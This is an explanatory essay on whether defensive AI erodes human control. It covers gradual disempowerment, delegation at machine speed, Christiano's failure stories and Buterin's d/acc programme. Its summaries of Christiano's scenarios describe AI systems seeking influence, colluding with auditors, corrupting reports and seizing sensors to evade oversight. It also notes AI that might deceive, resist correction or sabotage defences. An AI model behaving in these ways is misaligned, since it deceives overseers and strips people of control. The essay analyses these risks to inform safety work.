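# Using AI to Defend Against AI, and Whether It Erodes Human Control

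## The question and the terms it needs

Defensive AI is the use of AI systems to protect people and institutions from attackers, accidents and other AI systems. Organisations adopt it largely because of its speed. In a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the attacker's software took more than 11,000 separate actions over a weekend, about one every fifteen seconds, and immediately replaced each failed attempt with another. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts behind these numbers. No analyst can review actions at that rate as they happen. A security team facing such an attack can let its own AI system lock accounts and disconnect machines without asking anyone, or it can require a person's approval for every step and fall behind.

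People disagree about whether a team that lets its AI act stays in control. Some fear that defending with AI lowers the risk of a sudden AI takeover only by making people dependent on automated systems they can no longer direct or do without. Others think that being able to stop an attack gives people more say over their own affairs. This view underlies Vitalik Buterin's call to speed up protective technologies ("defensive acceleration").

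The dispute concerns three uses of AI. In cyber defence, AI systems find and repair software flaws, and detect and stop intrusions. When AI oversees AI, one system reads the actions or reasoning of another and flags or blocks what looks wrong. In crisis response, AI systems recommend or take action when an emergency, such as a market crash or a military alert, develops faster than the people in charge can respond.

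### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from people against their will. Writers usually picture a sudden takeover, in which a system whose goals differ from its makers' behaves well for a time, then quickly gains an advantage that nobody can reverse. In theory, resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal strongly enough would tend to acquire them and to resist correction. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of properties that would make this possible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. The models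 in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the judgement does not cover the agents of 2026.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI fills the roles they had in each, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to the takeover story, and argued that the outcome could be as bad and as permanent as a takeover.

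The two differ less clearly in speed than their names suggest. Disempowerment could take years, but a slow process can end abruptly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes one pattern in which threats and weaknesses accumulate until some trigger causes a loss of control.

Takeover and disempowerment differ more sharply in intent. A takeover requires AI systems that work against human control, while disempowerment requires only that firms, governments and individuals each follow their own incentives, and it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and then stop overseeing them. They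 may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Researchers have focused mostly on active loss of control.

The distinction affects which remedies work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies overdependence, including an inability to agree on switching systems off, as "accidental" loss of control, and prescribes responses that work like circuit breakers. These responses suit automated systems caught in an escalating contest for resources, but they address dependence poorly because people rely on the systems too much to shut them off.

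The warning signs also differ. Researchers can test a model for deception or self-preservation before anyone deploys it, although a model that deceives well might pass. No comparable test exists for gradual disempowerment, and there may be no single incident to investigate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control, in military systems as elsewhere, may shrink so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. Ordinary indicators could even improve as this happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly while a falling share of its activity serves what people want.

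### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all, however imperfectly. Part of their answer is that people steer them explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. They think implicit influence matters more. Institutions need human labour and judgement to run, so their leaders have a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without that need, so its effect is easy to overlook.

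The economy shows how losing the implicit support also weakens the explicit one. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI systems do the work instead, workers lose the power to strike and then, as their incomes shrink, much of their power as customers.

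The corresponding resource for the state is tax. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, so they can be less accountable to those citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages.

Their account of armies, police and intelligence services is the part most relevant to defence. People who staff these forces can restrain a government in two ways. If it badly mistreats the population its soldiers and officers come from, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse orders, individually or as whole organisations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security services. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance could weaken revolt as a last resort by letting a state predict and stop unrest before it puts any pressure on the government. In this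 part of the argument, unlike in the takeover story, the danger comes from machines that obey orders.

Competition speeds up the process, because firms and states that insist on close human oversight may fall behind rivals that drop it. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be rich, elections continue, and politicians formally decide, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Any human review of those systems might itself need more AI. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs.

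This argument rests on incentives, and the American figures and the oil states illustrate it without testing it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so their society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that real societies interpret new technologies, organise against them and fight over them, so the path may branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies would use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička's objection weakens the forecast of catastrophe more than it weakens the proposed mechanism. Resistance could well interrupt the drift, but the mechanism would weaken the strikes, votes and refused orders that resistance depends on, so resistance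 has its best chance early, while institutions still need people.

### Delegation, dependence and control

Delegation means letting a system decide or act without a person approving each step. Dependence means that the system's users could not bear the consequences of withdrawing it. A company that lets software quarantine suspicious email has delegated a task. If staff could switch the software off and manage with some annoyance, the company does not depend on it. Dependence can also grow where there is little delegation. Doctors might sign off on every scan that an AI system reads and still, after some years, be unable to read scans without it.

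Neither condition amounts to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for a lasting loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way to restore it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly holds that a person's deference to an AI system is not a problem in itself but becomes one when, for example, it distorts their picture of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own.

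Formal authority is the right to overrule or stop a system. Effective control is the practical ability to do so, with understanding and at a bearable cost. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how the two come apart: an organisation keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the machines, but has no workable alternative to them, so the right to switch them off is worth little. Their test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. They list six things that bear on the ability to intervene:

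- whether people can locate the process that is causing harm
- whether they can observe what it does
- whether someone has effective authority to step in
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts
- how far important functions depend on the system
- whether an independent fallback exists.

They write this ability as a function of the six factors without specifying the function, so it can be used as a checklist but not to calculate a score.

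"Control" has two meanings in this literature, and some of the disagreement about defensive AI comes from mixing them. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not that involves command over any AI. A hospital whose AI system repels every intrusion, but which nobody dares to switch off, has lost control in the first sense but may still have it in the second, because it can treat its patients. If a ransomware gang overwhelms another hospital's closely supervised but slow defence, the staff can still halt their AI system but cannot treat anyone. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it, and that control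 comes in degrees, at different levels and for different people.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe human involvement by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used three positions in its interim advice of August 2026, which Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* summarises. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. A defensive system, for example, would need an analyst's approval before disconnecting a server. With a person on the loop, the system acts while the person watches and can intervene, for example by reconnecting the server. With people out of the loop, the system acts without review, and they learn of the action only afterwards, if at all.

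These labels describe formal authority. Whether a person on the loop has effective control depends on how fast the system acts. According to earlier NCSC guidance, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, problems are harder to spot when a system acts faster than people can review. At machine speed, which is too fast for a person to be consulted on each step, someone nominally on the loop is in practice out of it.

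The NCSC also advises organisations to consider trying out autonomous agents during office hours before running them at night or at weekends, and to keep the ability to "pull the plug" at any moment, which may mean cutting network connections as well as stopping the program. This is sensible advice for AI agents in general, but defenders can follow only part of it because they do not choose when an attack comes. The two busiest days of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, were a Saturday and a Sunday.

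### Four signs to look for

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across societies, for instance by the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Four signs can help gauge human influence within a single security team or control room.

Delegation can be measured as the share of a system's actions that it takes without approval. This percentage can mislead, because a system that blocks a million junk emails without approval but seeks it for every server shutdown will score close to 100%. The share of consequential actions taken without approval is more informative, especially for actions that are hard to undo.

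A team could report that people approve every action its defensive system takes and still have almost no effective control over it. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval without real scrutiny protects little. If the system acted as often as the attacker did over that July weekend, four analysts working in parallel around the clock would have one minute for each decision.

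The most direct measure of an organisation's dependence on an AI system is what it loses when the system is off. A planned shutdown for a shift or a weekend would reveal this, as would an outage. If a second supplier's AI takes over during that time, the organisation has shown that it can do without one supplier, but not that it can do without AI.

That leaves the question of whether people can still do the work themselves, even if more slowly. Losing the system may do serious harm even when the staff remain skilled, because there are too few of them to handle the volume. An organisation can fix that by hiring, but lost skill takes far longer to rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once a task looks likely to be automated, employers and workers have less reason to invest in learning it, so expertise may begin to decline while people still approve every action.

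## The argument that defence drives delegation

The fear that defending with AI makes people dependent on it rests on a chain of seven claims. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supplied several of them in *What failure looks like* (2019) and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, supplied others. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

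1. Some threats act at machine speed.
2. A person cannot approve each defensive action quickly enough to stop them.
3. Defenders who let their systems act without approval therefore do better than those who do not.
4. Other defenders have to follow or become the easier targets.
5. With machines acting on all sides, important systems grow too fast and complex for people to run without AI.
6. Withdrawing the AI then costs more than its users can bear.
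7. People keep the formal authority to overrule or stop the AI but lose effective control of it.

The first three claims are empirical, and anyone with records of real attacks can check them. The fourth concerns incentives and holds only where being slow harms the defender. The fifth and sixth are forecasts, although an organisation can test the sixth on itself with a planned shutdown. The seventh needs little separate evidence, because people who can neither follow a system nor stop it without unacceptable harm have lost effective control by definition.

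### Speed and approval

The Hugging Face intrusion, in which the intruder acted about every fifteen seconds, shows that some threats move faster than people can respond. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, gives more routine examples: a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords, a flood of traffic, and a computer that is already sending data to an intruder. If an organisation required a person to approve every response to these, the approval would be a formality, and the organisation would probably drop the requirement.

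In a hypothetical example, a security team receives 100 alerts an hour, and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one. That is 300 minutes of work an hour, so the team needs five analysts on duty. If attackers automate and alerts rise tenfold, checking each one as carefully takes 50 analysts on duty, or about 210 staff working 40-hour weeks to cover nights and weekends. A team that keeps five analysts on duty can either spend 18 seconds on each alert or check a random one in ten and leave the rest to software.

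Reviewing a sample works well for errors that the software repeats, since after 22 repetitions there is a 90% chance that an analyst has seen at least one. But an error that happens only once, such as shutting down the wrong hospital server, goes unreviewed nine times in ten. Analysts could instead give every alert 18 seconds, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how review under this kind of pressure becomes a rubber stamp, because the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the recommended answer.

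Even when a machine must act too fast for people to approve each action, they can still decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes an "action envelope", a set of reversible actions that a responsible person authorises beforehand and that the machine may then take at full speed. Any other action needs approval first, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to wait.

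Whether delegation helps defenders depends on what was slowing them down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains the incentive to automate using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. Suppose a response has ten steps, each of which takes a person one minute and a machine almost no time. Automating the first step cuts the total from ten minutes to nine, but once eight steps are automated, automating the ninth cuts it from two minutes to one, which doubles the speed. The benefit of removing a person therefore grows as fewer people remain in the process.

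Some delays have nothing to do with approval. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years with unrepaired flaws because operators cannot interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. An AI system that writes a repair in seconds does little to help these operators. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect attackers to keep an advantage in critical infrastructure, while frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attacks better. The third claim is true of intrusions in progress but much weaker for old equipment.

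### From advantage to dependence

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the later steps mainly for the economy. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect those who hold back to lose out to competitors. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up, a process they call "self-reinforcing dependence". The systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, go on to supervise whole departments, and eventually manage supply chains that no person could. By then people have lost the skills to take over, and stopping the systems would deprive them of their livelihoods.

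In the military version of the argument, a force without AI would be outmatched, so no government can safely remove AI from its forces. Officials make a series of small, sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, and authority gradually passes to the machines without anyone seizing power.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no measurements for this sequence. They compare AI to the power grid, which no country could switch off without immense harm. The comparison supports the claim about withdrawal, but it also shows that dependence and control can coexist. Engineers understand the grid, governments regulate it, and both can change it piece by piece. Dependence removes control only if people also lose the ability to understand and alter what they depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider the outcome inevitable either. They say independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed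 procedures for switching over can make interruption less harmful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* itself shows the pull towards adoption. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that militaries may cede authority to AI, but then describe AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into command and control as increasingly essential to military strength.

AI companies provide the best current evidence on whether complex work outgrows human supervision. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people see at most about 0.0001%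 of the agents' activity.

People at these companies still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. The figures show that a company can hand over most execution and review within a short time, but not that it would be unable to take the work back. Taking it back may become harder the longer the company waits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI for long periods erodes the skills that supervision needs. AI developers are also an extreme case, since they build the tools themselves and race one another to use them, so a water company, for example, might stop delegating much earlier.

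### Christiano's two scenarios

*What failure looks like* explains why defences against AI would have to be automated. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would perform well in order to gain it, so training might not remove it. Christiano calls efforts to suppress such systems "immune systems". These defences work only while the defender understands something that the influence-seeker does not. Once AI systems can outthink people, the immune systems must consist largely of AI, and the same training could make that AI seek influence as well.

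AI systems that seek influence would make themselves useful for a long time. The danger comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery first becomes impossible and one failure can set off others. It might also come without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then discover that their means of responding have the same fault.

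Christiano also worried that if people dealt promptly with small failures, they might get no medium-sized warning before a disaster. They have since had such warnings. Pistillo and colleagues describe a first series of real losses of control in 2026, which were serious but containable and involved all the leading AI companies.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the defences work until near the end of the story. People reward the AI systems for making things look good on every available measure, and the systems pursue that. Drones become so common that criminals can use them without being traced, and every city needs automated defences against drones that would otherwise "steal and kidnap and extort". New rules and extra surveillance eventually make attacks traceable, which ends the emergency. People can tell that they are safe, but they cannot understand how the rules or the surveillance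 work, and AI systems maintain both.

Auditing develops in the same way. Early in the story, an automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the communications that would reveal the loss. People respond sensibly, and their repairs work for years. They penalise any result that later proves false, install more cameras and check the machines that do the auditing ("We audit the auditors").

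Eventually, however, machines have also built the sensors and communication lines, and people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system. Some auditors report that all is well. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a danger but cannot demonstrate it in terms people understand. Sceptical auditors protect people only while people can follow their evidence. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres so that the reports stay perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

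People in the story see the risk long before this. For a while they can still shut down the automated economy, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The United States would therefore need China to shut its own down too.

Both scenarios bear on the fear that defence replaces the risk of a sudden takeover with dependence. In Christiano's account, dependence makes a successful takeover possible. Automated defence prevents many smaller disasters, and people come to rely on it so heavily that they cannot survive its failure. If that is right, defensive AI could lower the risk of takeover in the near term and raise it later.

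Christiano did not present the 2021 story as his forecast. He assumed that alignment was harder than he expected and society more competent, and placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the story, the world goes from "kind of weird" to explosive change in about three years, while his own guess was three to thirty. He thought a much slower pace would make the scenario significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. The story also includes little about alignment research, which AI systems would help with.

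In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said that AI systems would do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and that stories with happy endings also include a stage where "good AI keeps bad AI in check". Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could take over if they all acted together, but people avoid reaching that stage until they have good reason to think the systems would not try. Christiano therefore treats delegation on this scale as close to a given, and safety as dependent on whether people can establish beforehand that the systems are trustworthy and will not all fail at once.

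### Copying a rival's strategy

Another of Christiano's ideas offers a more hopeful answer to hostile AI, though it also leads towards delegation. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers people who use aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what they want, to compete with AI systems that have other goals. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

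The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. If it holds, and people start with 99% of the world's resources while unaligned AI systems start with 1%, people should end with about 99% of the influence. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy. The assumption is encouraging for defenders because it means they do not need to be cleverer than an attacker, as long as their tools are as good and their resources greater.

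Christiano also considered how the assumption might fail:

- Nobody may know how to align powerful AI, in which case people have no trustworthy system to do the copying.
- Some people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. It would then gain a larger share of long-run influence, which Christiano saw as a one-time advantage.
- Even if alignment is well understood, some people may ignore it, or hand their resources to an unaligned AI because this "seemed like a good idea at the time".

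He worried that people may not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI would give them new opportunities to damage it.

In the discussion that followed, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that accepts correction from its owner must also respect the owner's mistakes, and will therefore lose to a rival that doesn't have to. Dai also argued that people cannot copy a strategy they cannot understand.

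Christiano replied that the owner would give the AI broad goals rather than narrow orders such as starting a car company. The owner would ask it to make money while keeping them in control of the company and its profits, or to acquire influence they could use later. The AI would have to work out which resources mattered and even whether the owner was still in control, which Christiano thought the owner might be unable to tell.

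This reply may preserve the assumption, but only if the owner delegates almost everything except the choice of final goals. An owner who vetoes every plan they cannot understand gives up strategies that a rival can still use. An owner who delegates this much could still be in control in Chin and colleagues' broad sense, because the AI achieves the owner's goals. But they would have lost most of their control in the narrower sense of overseeing and halting an AI system.

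The assumption is even less reliable in armed conflict. The proof about games applies when one player's gain is the other's loss, but a war can ruin both sides. If people fear ruin more than an AI system does, they may give way even when the two are equally strong. They also cannot copy a surprise attack that has already destroyed their ability to respond.

### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people have much control to lose. "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" he asks in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Christiano grants part of this. He said in his 2023 talk that he could not explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse and trusted that someone had reasons for it. He did not think it bad in itself that most people understand little of what keeps them alive. The change would be that no person anywhere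 understood the warehouse, or at least that most of those who did were not human.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answers Cowen that no single group was ever in charge, but that people could eventually replace a system that failed them badly enough. They could do this because the system needed their cooperation, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. Cowen's question refutes the simple view that people lose control whenever they stop understanding something, but it does not show that they could still replace an automated defence that no one understands, particularly if it also protects them from attack.

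Cowen's other objection is that rival AI systems are likely to keep one another in check if AI is cheap and widely owned. An AI that faithfully serves a person or organisation would then extend their power, as a good lawyer does. *The social consequences of AI delegation* lends this some support, noting that AI advice can bring expertise to people who could not afford a professional. A small clinic might similarly get a standard of protection that only large banks had before.

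Mowshowitz replies that obedient AI does not solve the problem. He argues that if every firm and government owns a highly capable AI, those who insist on making their own decisions lose to those who put the AI in charge, so each owner has a reason to hand over control. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further, arguing that artificial general intelligence will absorb power rather than grant it. He defines such intelligence as systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and an intelligence that matches or exceeds the best humans. He favours powerful AI tools that lack this combination, and thinks security agencies could make them "a true source of defense".

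Cowen's case is therefore strongest when the AI has a limited task and its owner can judge the results. The case weakens as the owner leaves that judgment to the AI too. It also matters whose power a faithful AI extends, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about security forces that never refuse an order.

A third objection is that people without effective defences lose control sooner, like the hospital that supervises its AI closely but cannot treat anyone after a ransomware attack. *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls for this kind of comparison, since delegation helps or harms particular people relative to some baseline. AI might also strengthen the institutions people use to govern themselves. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists better record-keeping and coordination and less corruption as possible gains, which depend largely on whether AI supports human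 oversight or replaces it.

This objection is correct about individual decisions. None of the seven claims gives a hospital under attack a reason to respond slowly, and the third claim assumes that delegation works. The argument is about what happens when thousands of defenders each make a reasonable choice. It is a good reason for them to care how they delegate and what they keep in reserve, but a poor reason to go without defence.

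### What defence adds to commercial pressure

Business competition could produce many of the same steps, but defence adds urgency because a defender has less freedom to wait. A retailer can test automated pricing for three months while a manager approves each change, whereas a security team has only minutes to respond during an intrusion. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that military pressure and perceived threats make speed, scale and autonomy seem more valuable. Fear can therefore push an organisation to delegate even if the threat turns out to be slower than expected.

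Secrecy makes the results harder to check. A bank that publishes exactly how its defensive AI makes decisions helps attackers get past it, so outsiders may have to take the system's safety on trust. Opponents add to the confusion. Christiano observed in his talk that a party to a conflict often makes it complex on purpose. Secrecy also undermines agreements to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail because each side would fear the other's hidden work.

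States also risk more than firms by refusing to automate or doing so late, since they may lose a war rather than customers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that failing to adopt superior AI may look irresponsible from a national security perspective. Discussing a race to automate AI research, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

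Rival states might be able to avoid this pressure to delegate by agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, since this would make all of them safer. Defenders cannot make such an agreement with a ransomware gang.

Unlike most businesses, defenders also have a security reason to limit their dependence on AI. If a hospital cannot function without its defensive AI, an attacker has a strong reason to disable that AI first. A fallback that staff know how to use therefore makes the hospital more secure, and is worth paying for even if nobody there worries about human control.

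## Whether defensive acceleration avoids the problem

Attacks create much of the pressure to delegate, so making attacks harder should relieve it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a programme for doing this. He argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the right direction automatically. He called the programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" stands for several words.

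### What each "d" means

Defensive technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them. "Differential" means speeding up these technologies rather than technology in general. "Decentralised" means that no small group controls the defences. "Democratic" means that people can decide things together, using tools such as Pol.is, which finds points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree.

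Buterin thinks defence and freedom support each other. Switzerland's mountains make it hard to invade, and he believes this helped it survive while leaving most power to its provinces. Similarly, he argues that if the internet were more secure, governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers.

A year later, Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) explained what goes wrong when one of the elements is missing. If many people hold power but attacking is easy, catastrophe is a constant risk, and so is someone posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently. If a central authority runs the defences, that authority may itself be the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. And if defenders try to hold technology back, those who cheat get ahead.

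*My techno-optimism* sorts defensive technologies into four classes:

- Large-scale physical defence is mostly infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war.
- Biological defence includes air filtering, ultraviolet light that disinfects air, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Cyber defence deals with attackers whom reasonable people would agree to call attackers. It includes secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate websites from the rest of the computer, and cryptography.
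- Information defence deals with cases where people may disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

Buterin does not claim that these technologies make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, safe. He accepts a version of the argument that competition drives delegation. He writes that in any competitive world, civilisations where "humans take a back seat" would outperform those that insist on control. He also doubts that people could keep giving orders to machines much cleverer than themselves. He suggests that an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could probably persuade the child to sign a release.

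His answer is to build tools that involve a person at every step and, eventually, to connect brains directly to computers. He expects a direct connection to cut each exchange between brain and computer from seconds to milliseconds. That might help a person approve actions faster, but it would not by itself shorten the time they need to think.

*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risks of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for oneself may become more important as AI improves. It also discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency. Much defensive AI would struggle to meet that standard. For example, a program that deletes suspicious messages keeps its user safe, but the user has little say if they cannot see what it deleted.

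### The reply to "AI 2027" and the fallback measures

In one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI system that already runs much of the world kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly as they are. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

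Buterin names three conditions for such defences to work. The leading AI must not control physical security everywhere, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He wants defenders to focus more on making potential victims harder to harm ("armor the sheep") and less on watching everyone for signs of danger ("hunt down all the wolves").

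He offers two fallback measures in case powerful AI arrives before the defences are ready. The first is legal liability for the harm AI does, which could fall on users, companies that offer AI as a service, developers, or the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. Making owners liable would give a laboratory, for example, a financial reason to secure its computers. But the laboratory might find it cheapest to buy an automated security service, so owner liability would not necessarily favour defences that people can do without.

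The second measure is a temporary global limit on computing hardware, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorise every device, so nobody could exempt their own.

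Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. The hardware limit would also stop any defensive AI that ran on the same machines. People could therefore use the limit safely only if their defences worked without that AI or ran on ordinary computers.

### One-time hardening and standing defence

Critics of defensive AI could say that Buterin's programme avoids a takeover only by hastening the loss of human control. Whether they would be right depends on the type of defence, since one-time hardening needs no further decisions once it is in place, while standing defence needs them continually. The examples below come from Buterin's essays, apart from automated intrusion response.

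| Defence | Kind | If the AI behind it stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and ultraviolet lamps | One-time hardening | They would go on cleaning the air |
| Repaired software flaws | One-time hardening | The repairs would stay in place |
| Formally verified code | One-time hardening | The program would run as before, but changes might have to wait |
| Sensors that detect new viruses | Standing defence | People might learn of an outbreak later |
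| A personal AI that filters out scams and manipulation | Standing defence | Its user would face them alone |
| AI that detects and stops intrusions | Standing defence | Staff would have to respond at human speed |

Hardening avoids the pressure to respond at machine speed. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, an attack on it fails no matter how fast it comes, and nobody has to approve a response.

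Hardening also leaves less work for standing defence. For example, if repairs prevented nine in ten of the alerts that overwhelmed the hypothetical team of five analysts, the team could again spend three minutes on each remaining alert.

The charge is much stronger against defences that keep making decisions. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI analyser that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that a person facing a "Wildly Superintelligent super-persuader" would have help from an AI almost as capable. Because the analyser runs locally, no company can take it away. But a user who needs it to recognise manipulation is poorly placed to notice when the analyser itself is wrong or manipulative. They depend on its loyalty, just as people who copy a rival AI's strategy depend on their own AI being aligned.

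Some standing defences leave the decisions to people, although people could come to depend on them for information. Users write and rate Community Notes, and an algorithm picks out the notes that people with different politics approve. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, a pocket air tester beeps when it detects the virus, and its owner decides whether to put on a mask.

His figures for airborne disease show how much may still depend on standing defence. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut transmission 18-fold.

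An epidemic shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case. Textbooks usually put measles at 12 to 18 new cases per infection where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would cut that to between 0.67 and 1. Cleaner air alone would leave it at 3 to 4.5, and the disease would still spread quickly. The programme therefore needs constant testing as well as filters, at least against the most contagious diseases. The 18-fold figure comes from multiplying the effects of the three measures, which assumes that they do not overlap, and Buterin does not show this.

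His defences become more automated as the attackers he imagines become more capable. The 2023 essay is mostly about filters, vaccines, secure devices and tools for collective judgement. In his reply to "AI 2027", where the enemy is superintelligent, he also imagines a wearable device that makes medicines and injects them into its owner in real time, so nobody could seriously review each injection.

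### Maintaining what AI has written

Hardening could still create dependence if AI does the work and people cannot maintain the result. Formal verification can limit this dependence. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An AI system can write the program and the proof, and a much simpler program can check the proof. Staff still need to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they do not have to follow how the AI found the proof.

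This kind of checking also helps if the AI is untrustworthy and might deliberately design poor defences to leave people vulnerable. Engineers can test an air filter before they install it, and a proof either passes the checker or fails. They have no equally conclusive test for an AI that responds to intrusions, because it could perform well for years and then fail during a critical attack, much as in Christiano's scenarios.

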